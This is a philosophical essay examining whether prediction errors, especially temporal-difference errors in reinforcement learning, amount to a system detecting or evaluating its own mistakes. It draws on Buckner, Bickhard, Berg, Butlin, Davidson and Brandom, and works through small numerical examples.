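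The sceptics' explanation also creates a problem for Buckner's theory. A raven that learns about peepholes improves equally at recognising when another raven can see and at recognising unobstructed lines. His definition therefore doesn't determine which of the two its representation was about, just as Dretske's didn't determine whether a representation was about flies or specks. Buckner's definition could distinguish the two only if the ravens learned from cases in which the line is open but the other bird can't see. The experiment shows that ravens can apply what they have learned in a new situation, as Buckner's theory predicts, but other theories of learning could predict this too. It didn't measure a prediction error or show a raven correcting one.

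### Circularity, backwards causation and arbitrariness

Buckner defines a representation's content by what error correction leads it to indicate, and he counts a prediction error as evidence that the representation has failed to indicate that content. This looks circular, because identifying the error seems to require knowing the content, which is itself identified through error. The view also seems to require that a state the agent may not reach for years affect the error it computes today.

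He replies that the agent compares its predictions with its current input and never compares anything with its forward-looking content. Suppose an animal mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck. It has learned to expect quacking and feathers from ducks, so it predicts them now. They don't appear, and this mismatch is the error. To compute it, the animal needs only simpler contents that it already has, such as a representation of quacking. It needs no information about how its concept of a duck will develop, which matters only when a theorist asks what the concept is about.

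This answers both charges, but it also shows how little the animal finds out. A real duck that keeps quiet would produce some of the same error, and the animal would then revise a representation it had applied correctly. Buckner sometimes writes as if revision happens only when something has been misrepresented, but the quiet duck is a counterexample. His more careful claim is that each failed prediction gives the system evidence of a mistake, and on that claim the quiet duck provides misleading evidence. Either way, the animal registers that the expected quacking didn't come. We can conclude that it misapplied the representation only if we also consider where its learning would lead, and the animal has no access to that.

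Buckner rejects the remaining objection, that the theory makes correctness arbitrary because whatever the agent ends up doing after an error becomes right. A revision can make the agent's representations worse, and if it does, it will usually cause more failed predictions and more revision. Which representations eventually prove stable depends on the environment as well as the learner. If the child started calling dogs "kitty" after her trip to the zoo, the dogs would soon behave in ways she didn't expect.

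This reply works only for mistakes that eventually show up as failed predictions. If no experience could help the animal tell a decoy from a duck, no revision would exclude the decoy, and the animal's concept would cover both. Buckner accepts this consequence and thinks scientists shouldn't attribute contents that go beyond what an agent could ever learn to discriminate. On his view, an agent may not notice a mistake when it makes it, but it must be capable of learning to avoid mistakes of that kind. Anyone who thinks we could be permanently and undetectably wrong about something will find this hard to accept.

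### Detecting an incoherence without correcting it

According to Buckner, Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski require only that an agent be able to detect the error, while he also requires a disposition to revise the representation so that the error becomes less likely. In *I err therefore I think* (2019), a summary of her book, Bielecka complains that Fodor, Dretske and Ruth Millikan explain how errors are possible but not how the system itself could detect them. Bickhard had made a similar demand before her.

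In Bielecka and Miłkowski's chapter *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, detecting an error means finding that representations don't cohere. If one clock shows three and another shows four, someone who doesn't know the time can still tell that at least one is wrong. The check is purely computational, so it doesn't presuppose that the system understands what its representations are about. The account therefore avoids the circularity that Buckner needed an argument to avoid.

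The two views differ on the case of a straw in a glass of water, which looks bent but feels straight. A person can detect this incoherence, yet the straw still looks bent to her. Bielecka and Miłkowski can say that she has detected a misrepresentation. On Buckner's account, her visual state would have no forward-looking content if nothing could ever revise it, although her belief about the straw could have some. Bielecka and Miłkowski's verdict seems better here, because a person can discover an error without being able to correct it.

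Coherent representations can still be false, just as two clocks from the same faulty batch may agree on the wrong time. *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?* (2020), a commentary on Bielecka's book, discusses cases in which a drive for coherence appears to lead a system into false representations. It concludes that these cases don't undermine coherence as the basis of a cognitive system's "epistemic hygiene".

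Bielecka and Miłkowski also deny that every mismatch a system registers concerns a representation. Their example in *Representationalism and Rationality* is the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine by closing a valve as the engine speeds up. The governor measures and corrects speed, but it cannot check whether its measurement is accurate. They contrast it with a controller that compares two or more independent speed indicators, and so can respond to signs that an indicator is inaccurate as well as to the speed.

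They apply the same reasoning to machine learning. Training a network involves computing the difference between expected and actual values, but they hold that this doesn't by itself make the network's states representations. After training, many networks stop changing and cannot detect discrepancies. They are more hopeful about networks that keep updating their predictions, and cite Buckner's work for this.

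Bielecka and Miłkowski hold that what a representation is about depends on biological function, as other teleosemantic theories do, whereas Buckner uses error detection to determine it. For Bielecka and Miłkowski, error detection gives truth and falsity a causal role, since a system that can detect its errors behaves differently when it has made one. So only Buckner holds that correction settles what counts as a mistake. On Bielecka and Miłkowski's view, something else must make a representation mistaken before the system detects the error.

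### Whether correction adds up to correctness

Hutto and Myin, the radical enactivists, doubt that any of this produces content. Salis (2022), in *The given and the hard problem of content*, summarises their Hard Problem of Content as the problem that science can make sense of covariance, but covariance doesn't constitute content. The number of rings in a tree varies with its age, yet the rings don't represent the tree as being any particular age, and they can't be false. Hutto and Myin accept that people who use language have thoughts that are true or false, but deny that such thoughts are the basis of all cognition.

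Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, agrees that covariance isn't content. One reason is that covariance is symmetrical. If the number of rings in a tree varies with its age, then its age varies with the number of rings, but the age doesn't represent the rings. But he denies that naturalistic theories of content rely on covariance alone. Some require a structural similarity between a representation and its object, as between a map and a city. Others depend on how a system uses information, or on the function that a state has acquired. He also thinks that Hutto and Myin apply a double standard, because explaining how a sentence can be true is just as hard as explaining how a mental state can be true.

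Buckner's theory adds to covariance a comparison between what a concept applies to now and what it will likely apply to later. When the child visited the zoo, her concept applied to both cats and tigers, but it was on course to exclude tigers. That difference leaves room for error, which a present correlation alone does not.

Hutto and Myin could still ask why the later state is correct and not merely later. A marble in a bowl also tends toward a stable point, and it isn't mistaken while it is still rolling. Buckner would answer that the marble predicts nothing, while the autoencoder changes because its predictions fail. But he describes these failures in terms of contents the animal already has. The decoy produces an error because the animal represents quacking and predicts it. Those simpler contents come from evolution and associative learning, and Hutto and Myin reject the theories that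 explain content in those terms. If they are right about the simpler contents, Buckner has described a process in which one set of correlations adjusts another.

Bielecka and Miłkowski's controller with two speed indicators faces a similar question. Each indicator covaries with the engine's speed, and the controller reacts when they disagree. An engineer can say that one of them must be wrong because she knows what they are for. Bielecka and Miłkowski think that biological function plays the same role in animals. Functions do supply a standard, but a heart that stops pumping has failed at its function without being false. They reply that a failure is representational only if the system responds to how accurate its states are, and the governor doesn't. This distinguishes the governor from the two-indicator controller, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who doubts that either has states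 that can be accurate or inaccurate.

Bielecka and Miłkowski also argue from action. Alice waits for a bus, not knowing that the company cancelled it the day before. Either she is irrational or she has a false belief, and the false belief is plainly the better explanation. The same reasoning applies to a dog that looks for a bone its owner has already dug up. They add that solitary animals learn from their mistakes without any social practice of calling things true or false, so language can't be what makes such mistakes possible.

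The dog example makes it harder to restrict error to language users, but a critic can still describe the dog's search as behaviour that used to lead to a bone and no longer does. Buckner would defend his description on practical grounds, since he argues that attributing ambitious contents helps scientists predict how an animal will respond to evidence of error. That is a good reason to attribute such contents, but Egan, who treats content as a useful gloss on a mechanism, could accept it too. The objection therefore succeeds against an account based on covariance alone, which none of these authors defends. It also shows that Buckner's theory depends on some other account of the simpler contents.

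### Why the theory doesn't simply carry over to δ

Buckner's theory is about learning to predict sensory input, which he calls a "dramatic shift" away from the reinforcement mechanisms in older theories such as Dretske's. He says comparative psychologists rarely use representational terms for behaviour driven by simple conditioning. He also distinguishes his view from Shea's, because Shea attributes content to components of a reward-learning system, whereas Buckner attributes it to the whole animal. The boundary between the two kinds of learning may not be sharp, since Buckner leaves open whether a large enough network with a simple learning rule could come to model the world implicitly.

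One could still try to apply his definition to a value estimate. Since TD updates tend to bring V(light) closer to the discounted reward that follows the light, that reward would be what V(light) is about, even when the estimate is far off. This would give the estimate a correctness condition without an observer having to choose one, and it is probably the best way to extend the theory.

But the extension weakens Buckner's reply to the charge of circularity. The animal with the decoy checks its prediction against current input, whereas on the step from the light to the tone, the TD learner can check V(light) only against another estimate, V(tone). Reward eventually enters, so the circle need not be vicious, but a defender would have to argue that reward counts as input in the relevant sense and that its influence reaches every estimate along the way. Bielecka and Miłkowski's test is no easier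 to pass, because V(light) is learned from V(tone) and their agreement is therefore not independent evidence that either is correct.

The two kinds of error also differ in what they can correct. An autoencoder compares a whole pattern of predicted stimuli with the pattern that arrives, so it can detect that the feathers were there but the quacking was missing, whereas a TD learner gets only one number, δ. Suppose a trained dog gets the same treat for fetching a duck or a decoy. Once its estimates are accurate, δ is zero in both cases and gives the dog no reason to tell them apart, although their smell and weight would soon produce sensory prediction errors. Unless δ can also change the features from which a learner computes its values, Buckner's theory could at most count a TD learner's estimates as wrong about reward.

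## The view that an error must matter to the system itself

In Buckner's theory, the standard for whether an agent is mistaken depends on its future learning, which the agent cannot access. Bickhard wants a standard that the agent can access now. His theory, interactivism, explains how an agent can register that something it anticipated has not happened, and why this is a failure for the agent rather than just something an observer would call a failure. A TD learner arguably registers failed anticipations, but it is much less clear that anything ever goes wrong for the learner itself.

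### Anticipations that can fail

Bickhard holds that a frog represents opportunities to flick its tongue and eat, not flies. Many other theories hold that a state of the frog's brain represents a fly because flies cause it, or because it tends to occur when flies are near. Bickhard regards such a link as mere contact with the environment. For him, the state begins to matter for representation when it leads the frog to set up an indication that it can now flick its tongue in a certain way and eat. That indication concerns what will happen if the frog acts, and it may be false.

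The frog needs such indications because it usually has several options. Two flies and a worm may be within reach while the shadow of a hawk makes it advisable to jump into the water, and the frog has to choose by the outcomes it anticipates. In more complex animals, the indications form large webs. Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, borrows an example from the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget. A child represents a toy block by anticipating that she can turn it over to see the back, drop it, chew it, or fetch it from the toy box later. If she has mistaken something else for a block, a closer look may falsify some of these anticipations.

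The theory would be circular if the frog had to represent an outcome in order to anticipate it. Bickhard avoids this by making the outcomes internal. The indication points to a state that the frog's nervous system may enter at the end of the interaction, much as one part of a computer program can point to another. Whether the system enters that state is a fact inside the system, and it can affect what the system does next.

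Bickhard also uses this account to answer an old sceptical argument, which holds that nobody can check their own representations because they would have to step outside themselves and compare those representations with the world directly. He thinks the argument must be wrong somewhere, since animals learn from their errors. On his account, an animal can check a representation by comparing the internal state it anticipated with the one that occurs, so it doesn't need to step outside itself.

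A failed anticipation gives the system little information about what was wrong. The tongue flick presupposes that the fly is still there, that the tongue works, and indefinitely many other conditions that the frog doesn't represent individually. The failure indicates that at least one of them didn't hold, but not which.

The TD learner in the light-and-tone example fits this description fairly well. On trial 4 it anticipated a reward signal that didn't come, and δ was negative. Bickhard has no reason to object that some TD errors compare one estimate with another, because he wants the comparison to be internal. The fit is worse when rewards are random. The anticipations he describes cover a range of outcomes and fail only if the interaction goes outside that range. With the lever that gives a reward of 1 on half of all presses, a system that anticipates "1 or 0" is right every time, whereas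 even an accurate TD learner computes an error after every press.

### Whether the system needs access to what makes it wrong

Bickhard makes the same objection to Millikan, who derives content from evolutionary history, to Dretske, who derives it from learning, and to Fodor, who derives it from causal laws. In Fodor's example, a horse on a dark night sets off someone's representation of a cow. Horses set off that representation only because cows do, but cows would set it off even if horses never did. Fodor uses this one-sided dependence to classify the horse as the error. Bickhard replies that a poison that mimics a neurotransmitter depends on the real one in the same way, yet a cell that responds to the poison doesn't misrepresent anything. Even if Fodor were right about which cases are errors, an organism couldn't use his test to find its own errors, because no organism has access to facts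 about what would have happened in other circumstances.

Bickhard also argues that history has no present effects of its own. Millikan imagined a lion that comes into existence by chance and is identical, molecule by molecule, to a lion in a zoo. The new lion's heart pumps just as well, but on her theory it has no function, because the lion has no ancestors. In *Interactivism*, Bickhard concludes that functions that depend on history make no difference to what happens. He extends the point to Dretske's claim that learning recruits a state because of what it indicates, arguing that this "because" can't be causal, since the organism has no access to the correlation between the state and what it indicates. This argument seems too quick. The young bird's pecks brought it meals because flies were usually there when the state occurred, so the correlation affected the bird through the meals.

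The demand for access is also too strong. A shopkeeper cannot observe the history that makes a banknote a forgery, but she can detect the forgery by its missing watermark because the two usually go together. An animal could likewise detect errors that depend on its history if something it can register, such as an empty mouth, usually accompanies them. Bickhard could reply that the shopkeeper knows what a missing watermark is a sign of, whereas the frog registers only the empty mouth. But on his own theory, the frog has no access to the content of its representation either. In *Interactivism*, he identifies that content with the presupposed conditions, and the frog has access only to an outcome that usually depends on them.

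Bickhard's argument from learning is better. If a system couldn't detect its errors, they couldn't guide what it learns, and animals do learn from errors. If detecting an error only means registering a discrepancy, the argument is sound, but Millikan and Dretske can add a discrepancy signal to their theories. If it means registering that a representation is false, TD learning looks like a counterexample, because it can improve estimates whether or not anything in it amounts to registering falsehood. Bickhard therefore needs a reason to count some discrepancies as errors for the system, and he looks for one in what the system needs to exist.

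### Norms from staying in existence

Bickhard distinguishes two ways in which things last. An atom stays as it is unless something hits it hard enough, even in isolation. A candle flame goes out if it is cut off from its surroundings, but it also helps to keep itself going, because its heat melts the wax, vaporises it in the wick and draws in fresh air. Bickhard says that a process serves a function for such a system if it helps the system continue to exist. This depends only on what is happening now, so the heart of a lion that came into being by chance would serve a function as soon as it pumped.

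Bickhard starts from facts about energy and derives something that can be true or false, with no observer to set the standard. A candle flame can only burn, even when the wax runs low, but a bacterium can change what it does. It keeps swimming while the concentration of sugar is rising and tumbles when the concentration is falling. Swimming helps it only under certain conditions, so by swimming it presupposes that those conditions hold. If they don't, the presupposition is false, and the bacterium itself is worse off.

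But an error can matter to a system that has no way to detect it. Van de Cruys (2017), in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, likewise traces value to an organism's need to keep its internal states within bounds. He describes how, when a mammal swallows the gut bacterium *E. coli*, the rise in temperature leads it to turn down its genes for using oxygen before it reaches the gut, where oxygen is scarce. In warm water with plenty of oxygen, the same response would presumably be a harmful mistake. Yet the population "learned" this response through natural selection, and no single bacterium had to represent an error. Conversely, a chess program can register each move by its opponent that it failed to predict, although its existence doesn't depend on any of them.

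Bickhard can require both conditions, so that neither the bacterium's mistake nor the chess program's counts as an error that the system detects for itself. But he then has to explain why survival has anything to do with truth. He says that activities which support the system are "true to their nature" and that those which don't are "false, or unfaithful". This uses "true" to mean faithful, as in "a true friend", and something can be faithful without representing anything correctly or incorrectly.

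Suppose a mouse runs for cover at every rustle, and 99 rustles in 100 are only the wind. A cat causes the other one, so running every time is a good policy. If the mouse represents a cat each time, it is usually wrong, and its errors help to keep it alive. Bickhard could answer that the mouse anticipates only that running will bring it to safety, which is true every time. This preserves the link between truth and usefulness, but it also implies that the mouse makes no error when it runs from the wind.

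Van de Cruys suggests a more convincing link between survival and accuracy. An animal that hears a rattlesnake needs to predict a snake, rather than a more agreeable source of the noise, so that it can prepare. Survival often depends on accuracy, which helps to explain why animals have accurate states, but this doesn't show that accuracy consists in helping them survive. Sailors depend on accurate charts to stay alive, for example, but a chart is accurate because it matches the coastline.

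### The enactive version

Enactivists, such as Francisco Varela and Ezequiel Di Paolo, also look for norms in systems that maintain themselves. They emphasise autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing continually produces its own parts and boundary. Because it has to keep doing this, events can be good or bad for it, and the world appears to it in terms of what helps or threatens it. Enactivists generally reject internal stand-ins for the world, whereas Bickhard keeps the word "representation" and applies it to anticipations.

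In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Rafiee and Richard Sutton, the developer of TD learning, apply this idea to machine learning. They ask whether an agent evaluates its own behaviour and whether the criteria come from the agent itself. An image classifier that learns from human labels does not evaluate its behaviour, and people supply the criteria. A controller that steers toward a target gets continuous feedback, but only about how far off it is at that moment. Reinforcement learning also assesses behaviour by its consequences over time.

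Reinforcement learning does no better than the controller at supplying its own criteria, because designers set the reward function. Rafiee and Sutton discuss methods that reduce this dependence on designers, for instance by rewarding an agent when its predictions improve. They conclude that norms arising from an agent's own organisation have not yet been realised in AI.

They credit reinforcement learning with evaluating behaviour, which does not by itself amount to evaluating a representation. A driver who forecast a slow journey can discover that the route is slow without discovering anything wrong with her forecast. So an agent could set its own criteria for success and still never assess its representations.

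### A learner with a body to look after

One way to bring the criteria closer to the agent is to derive reward from the state of its body. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed this in 2014 under the name of homeostatic reinforcement learning. The body has a set point for each quantity it regulates, such as glucose or temperature, and the drive, D, measures how far the body is from its set points. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

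r = D(before) − D(after)

In a simple example, a single quantity has a set point of 10, and the drive is its distance from that point. An animal at 6 eats a meal worth 3 and reaches 9. Its drive falls from 4 to 1, so the reward is 3. If an animal already at 9 ate the same meal, it would reach 12 and its drive would rise from 1 to 2, so the reward would be −1.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent which maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, if γ is below 1. The discounted total of rewards equals the present drive minus (1 − γ) times the discounted total of later drives. The present drive is fixed, so the agent can increase its total reward only by reducing its later deficits. The result fails when γ = 1, because the intermediate drives cancel out and only the first and last affect the total.

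This seems to give Bickhard much of what he asks for, since the reward now depends on what the body needs. But the learner still computes δ by the same formula. A programmer could record the hungry learner's states and rewards and feed them to a learner without a body. Given the same starting estimates, both would compute the same errors and make the same corrections. If only the hungry learner's errors matter to it, the difference must lie in what depends on those errors, not in the signal. Bickhard can accept this, because he locates norms in the whole system's dependence on its surroundings.

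Even a learner with a body may fail to detect errors that matter to it. Keramati and Gutkin suppose that an animal estimates the benefit of food from its taste, before digestion. A sweetener without calories could then produce a reward of 3 while the deficit stays at 4. δ would raise the animal's estimate for the sweetener until the estimate matched this reward, and δ would then be zero. The animal would have learned something false by the standard of its own body, but δ would stay at zero unless another process corrected the taste-based estimate.

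In a simulation, the deficit is a number in a computer, and the program may end the run if the number grows too large. Keeping the number low probably isn't survival by Bickhard's definition. The computer draws power whether or not the simulated animal eats, and the stored program persists without doing anything, as an atom does. Even if the simulated animal is a pattern of activity that ends when it doesn't eat, the pattern ends because of a rule that a programmer wrote, and eating contributes nothing to the physical processes that keep the pattern running.

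In *Interaction and Representation*, Bickhard expects representation to emerge in machines as well as in living things. A robot that has to find its own charger is closer to the bacterium than the simulated animal is, because the robot's actions supply the energy it needs to keep acting. A robot with a flat battery can be restarted years later, but this can't be what separates robots from living things, because a frozen human embryo can also wait for years. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether self-maintenance in an artificial agent would concern its battery, its hardware or the skills it has learned.

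### Whether the error has to be felt

An error could matter to an agent because it affects the agent's survival or because it feels bad. In *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, Berg (2026) claims that valence, the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience, is the same thing as goal-relative prediction error. On his view, even a simple reinforcement learner has a minimal kind of experience.

Berg starts from the fact that learning needs a direction. A loss of 0.3 measures a network's error but doesn't determine which way the network should change, so the signal that guides learning must have a sign. Felt valence is also positive or negative, comes in degrees and makes an agent seek or avoid things. Berg argues that the signal and felt valence are one property, just as heat is molecular motion and not something that accompanies it. He thinks anyone who describes a system as registering that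 things are bad for it and learning to avoid them has already described negative valence.

The argument conflates two kinds of sign. A network's gradient has a sign for each adjustable weight, and a positive sign means only that raising that weight would raise the loss. The same update usually contains many positive and negative signs, none of which marks anything as good or bad. The sign of δ is a better candidate because it distinguishes outcomes that exceed a prediction from those that fall short. But sharing this structure with a judgment of good or bad doesn't show that it is one. A bank's software also computes signed differences between balances and targets, and could use them to adjust its later decisions.

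Berg also appeals to experiments in which people's expectations change how they feel. Bingel and colleagues gave volunteers the same heat and the same dose of the painkiller remifentanil. When the volunteers expected relief, the drug's benefit doubled, and when they expected more pain, it disappeared. This is good evidence that expectation affects pain, but the effect would be reversed if the feeling depended on δ alone. The same heat should then feel worse to someone who expected relief, because it is worse than predicted, and better to someone who expected more pain. Berg says that such expectations change the reference points the brain uses to assess what it receives. That may be right, but then the feeling depends on more than the gap between the outcome and the prediction.

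### The expected penalty and the shifted rewards

Berg himself describes a case that is a problem for the identity. When an agent expects a large penalty and receives it, there is almost no prediction error, but he says the agent's state is still negative because "an active goal is being thwarted". He is surely right about feeling, since an injection still hurts a patient who knows exactly how much it will hurt.

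If the penalty is 10 and ends the episode, an agent that fully expects it has V(s) = −10, so δ = −10 + 0 − (−10) = 0. Berg gives the formula for δ as his example of the evaluation he identifies with valence, and by that formula the agent feels nothing. He could say instead that valence compares the outcome with the agent's goal rather than its prediction. Valence would then be strongly negative here, but it would no longer be the signal that drives learning, which is zero. That would be hard to reconcile with Berg's view that there is no feeling without learning.

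The problem isn't limited to single penalties. Take a task that never ends, with γ = 0.9, and subtract 10 from every reward. The true value of every state falls by 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Once the learner's estimates have also come down by 100, its error is:

(r − 10) + 0.9(V(s′) − 100) − (V(s) − 100) = r + 0.9V(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the original δ. The changes of −10, −90 and +100 cancel. For example, a learner that receives 5 at every step has estimates of 50, and δ = 5 + 45 − 50 = 0. If each reward falls to −5, its estimates settle at −50, and δ = −5 − 45 + 50 = 0. The best choice of actions doesn't change either, because every course of action loses the same 100. (In a task that the agent could bring to an end, a penalty at every step would give it a reason to stop sooner.)

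If valence is δ, a life of constant rewards and a life of constant penalties feel the same once the learner is used to them. The change would hurt only for a while, because δ is 10 lower right after it and the difference shrinks as the estimates fall. Berg could accept this, since people get used to many things. He cites Rutledge and colleagues, who replicated in more than 18,000 people the finding that momentary happiness depends on recent expectations and prediction errors. But momentary happiness is only part of valence, and chronic pain can be entirely predictable and still hurt.

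The same calculation undermines Berg's suggestion that the training of today's AI models may be predominantly negative experience because each update comes from a loss. A developer could subtract 1,000 from the loss throughout training, so that it was always far below zero, without changing any gradient. The learning process therefore gives no reason to call the experience negative.

Homeostatic reward has a similar gap because it measures the change in a deficit, not its size. An animal whose deficit stays at 8 receives a reward of 8 − 8 = 0 at every step, the same as an animal that has no deficit. Van de Cruys identifies valence with the rate at which prediction errors shrink or grow. On this view, a fully expected penalty also has no valence, because its prediction error stays at zero.

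Carruthers's account in *On Valence* (2023) handles these cases better. He holds that valence represents adaptive value, roughly how good or bad something is for the organism. An error signal arises when an outcome's valence is higher or lower than expected. On this view, valence is closer to r than to δ, and the badness belongs to the penalty rather than the error. A fully expected penalty can therefore have a valence of −10 and an error of zero. Carruthers also thinks valence can be unconscious, so an outcome could matter in this sense to an agent that feels nothing.

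### What a valenced experience evaluates

Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, asks what functional conditions a conscious state must meet to be a valenced experience. The state must pick out something present or imagined, such as an action, a state or a stimulus, and motivate an action that implies an evaluation of that thing. For example, withdrawing from a rearing cobra implies a negative evaluation of the cobra, and repeating an action implies a positive evaluation of the action. A rat that turns left at a junction merely because of past conditioning doesn't thereby evaluate the junction. Butlin adds, more tentatively, that valenced states feed into further cognition rather than causing actions directly.

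The motivation can work through learning, so a TD error might qualify when it makes an agent more or less likely to repeat an action. Unlike Berg, however, Butlin doesn't require learning. The Go program AlphaGo used a value network to evaluate positions it might reach. Butlin regards these evaluations, which are value estimates rather than errors, as possible candidates, although AlphaGo received no rewards and learned nothing while it used them. He thinks that a simple network doesn't evaluate an input if the reward arrives only after the network has processed it, assuming that any experience would have to arise during the processing.

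Butlin also replies to the claim that only living, self-maintaining systems have the interests that valenced experience requires. Animals have valenced experiences about events outside their bodies, including reproduction, which may not help them survive. A non-living system could replicate the internal processes behind these experiences, and Butlin thinks conscious experience depends on internal features. Bickhard would dispute this last step because he describes being far from equilibrium as a relation between a system and its environment, so two systems could match internally but differ in whether anything is at stake for them. Reproduction is harder for him to explain, because a salmon that dies after spawning has hardly failed by its own standards.

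Even if Berg were right that δ is felt, the feeling would not be an assessment of the estimate. Suppose a lever always pays 10. One agent expects 5 and another expects 15, so their estimates are equally wrong, but the first gets δ = 5 and the second δ = −5. On Berg's account, the first agent's mistake feels good and the second agent's feels bad. Butlin includes thoughts among the things that a valenced experience can evaluate, so an agent could in principle feel uneasy about a forecast. But that unease would have to apply to both estimates, since they are equally wrong, whereas δ is positive for one and negative for the other. Whether an outcome helps an animal survive is also different from whether the animal predicted it correctly. An animal that finds twice as much food as it expected made a wrong prediction, but it is more likely to survive the winter.

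## The view that self-evaluation requires understanding that one can be wrong

An animal can make a wrong prediction, and do better or worse because of it, without thinking that it was wrong. Living things make mistakes in this sense all the time. *To Err Is (Not Only) Human*, an article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, suggests that even blood platelets may do so when a protein that resembles collagen sets off clotting. Oderberg (2025), in *Getting it Wrong*, adds that a mistake need not have been avoidable.

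Recognising a mistake as one's own seems to require more than an error signal. The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that it requires the concept of a belief, and that only creatures with a language have this concept. If he is right, a temporal-difference (TD) error can guide learning but can't be a self-evaluation.

### Davidson on surprise

In *Rational Animals*, Davidson starts from a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat toward an oak, but the cat swerves and climbs a maple, and the dog barks up the oak. Malcolm says that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, so Davidson asks whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. For a person these are different beliefs, because she could hold one without the other. Davidson sees no way of telling them apart in the dog. He also thinks that nobody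 can have a belief about a tree without many other beliefs, such as that trees grow and need water.

He admits that this only suggests there can't be much thought without language. His main argument is about surprise, and it has four steps:

1. Anyone who has beliefs can be surprised.
2. To be surprised, she must be aware of a contrast between what she believed and what she now believes, and so come to believe that her earlier belief was false.
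3. To believe that, she needs the concept of a belief, which is the concept of a state that can be true or false.
4. Only communication in a language could give her this concept.

Davidson's example is a man who believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. The man is surprised because he realises that he was wrong. Having the belief and then losing it isn't enough for surprise, though a creature without beliefs could still be startled. Davidson claims that nobody could have enough beliefs to have any at all without being open to surprises of this kind, but he doesn't claim that people think about their beliefs whenever they think.

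As an argument about belief in general, this has gaps. Davidson says that if he has a belief, something might change his mind, but he distinguishes a change of mind from surprise. A dog that finds the oak empty might stop expecting the cat there without thinking that its expectation was false. Davidson asserts that a believer must be capable of more than this, but he doesn't show it. He also admits that he doesn't know how to show that language is the only source of the concept of truth, and offers an analogy instead. Someone bolted to the ground could tell the direction of many objects but not their distance, whereas someone who can move can triangulate. Similarly, Davidson thinks that two people get the idea of how an object really is by responding to it and talking about it with each other.

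A claim about self-evaluation needs neither of these disputed steps. One can accept that dogs have beliefs, and that concepts don't require language, and still deny that a dog ever finds one of its own beliefs to be false. This denial needs only the middle of Davidson's argument. To find oneself mistaken is to regard an earlier state as having been false, and nobody can do that without some understanding that such states can be false. This premise is much harder to reject than Davidson's conclusion about animals.

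How much understanding self-evaluation requires is less clear. *Davidson's Master Argument* separates a robust concept of belief from a more deflationary one, and it is the deflationary concept that Davidson ties to the idea of objective truth. A child who looks for a toy in a box and finds the box empty might grasp that things aren't as she took them to be, long before she can work out what other people believe.

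An agent may also notice a contrast without noticing an error. Butterfill, in *Awareness of Belief*, imagines that Tom thinks it isn't raining and is aware that Molly thinks it is. If Tom treated the difference like a difference in taste, he would be aware of two conflicting beliefs without finding a mistake in either. Davidson would say this isn't possible, because he thinks being aware of a belief involves appreciating that it could be false.

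### What a large δ lacks

Suppose a learner's reward is the coin, worth 1, and its estimate for reaching into the pocket is also 1. The pocket is empty and the episode ends, so δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. With α = 0.5, the estimate falls to 0.5. Davidson would call this no more than a change of mind.

After the update, the learner no longer stores its old estimate. One could recover it by subtracting αδ from the new one (0.5 − (−0.5) = 1), but the learner never does this and would have no use for the result. An engineer could easily add a log of past estimates, which would give the learner two different numbers. But two records can differ without either having been false when it was made, as when an address book lists a friend's old and new addresses. To judge its old estimate false, the learner would have to treat both numbers as estimates of the same quantity, whose value doesn't depend on what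 anyone estimates.

The error signal doesn't supply the idea that one can be wrong, because neither of the predictions it compares is the true value. Davidson says that an animal may learn, in the sense of changing its behaviour in ways that get it more food, and may respond to new stimuli as it did to old ones, without grasping "the contrast between what is believed and what is the case". This description roughly fits a reinforcement learner.

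The size of δ doesn't measure surprise in Davidson's sense either. Someone who knows that a lever delivers a reward half the time isn't surprised when it does, although δ is 0.5. If the man with the empty pocket had found a token worth exactly as much as the coin, he would have been surprised, but δ would have been zero.

Davidson considers the reply that attributing beliefs to animals helps us to explain what they do. He answers that an observer who knew nothing about engineering might also explain a heat-seeking missile's behavior by saying that it wanted to destroy an aircraft. He thinks a better explanation is that the people who built the missile had that desire and the relevant beliefs. This kind of explanation only partly applies to a reinforcement learner. Its designers choose the reward, but they may not know what estimates it will reach, and it may be that nobody ever believed the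 light was worth 0.6875. The estimates are the learner's own in a way that the missile's guidance is not, but having its own estimates is different from assessing them.

The philosopher Donald Weiss imagined a creature that seems to assess its own beliefs. Arthur is a superdog from another planet who hatches on Earth and never meets anyone. He knows how to soften metal in a fire and hammer it out, but one day he finds a metal that stays hard. He tries again more slowly, paces about, and then sits still for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. A TD learner in his place would lower its estimate for hammering hot metal after each failure, and might find the bigger fire by trial and error. Arthur appears instead to have worked out what was wrong with his earlier belief.

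Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has reflective thoughts, though he complains that Weiss's description begs the question. Since Arthur has no language, Davidson has to deny that he is surprised, which is hard to accept if the story is even coherent. But the story is evidence only against the claim that reflective thoughts require language. Our reason for believing that Arthur found a mistake is that he seems to understand that he made one.

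### Answering to other people and to things

Robert Brandom, another American philosopher, makes the social side of this view central. He holds that claiming something means taking on a commitment that other people can hold you to. Someone who says that a ball is red commits herself to its being coloured, whether or not she has thought about it, and a listener can object if she later denies it. Since her own opinion about her commitments isn't final, she can get them wrong. A parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things may be just as reliable, but it doesn't give reasons or ask for them, so it hasn't made a commitment that others could hold it to.

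After trial 3 of the light-and-tone example, the learner estimated 0.5 for the light and 0.875 for the tone. If the tone always follows the light, these estimates can't both be right, because no reward comes in between and γ is 1. The next δ reduces the inconsistency, much as a speaker might withdraw one of two conflicting claims. On Brandom's view, though, the learner can't acknowledge the conflict as a fault, because it takes part in no practice in which it must answer to anyone for being inconsistent.

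In *Brandom and the brutes*, Griffin objects that Brandom has no good reason to reserve thought about the world for language users, and that considerable evidence is against him. Another worry is that a community may not be able to supply the standard of correctness. If a whole village wrongly believes that its well is safe, mutual criticism won't make the water clean. Brandom tries to allow for this by having each speaker distinguish what others take to be true from what is true, as that speaker sees it. Davidson thinks that two people could understand each other even if one spoke only Sherpa and the other only English, so neither has to follow the other's rules.

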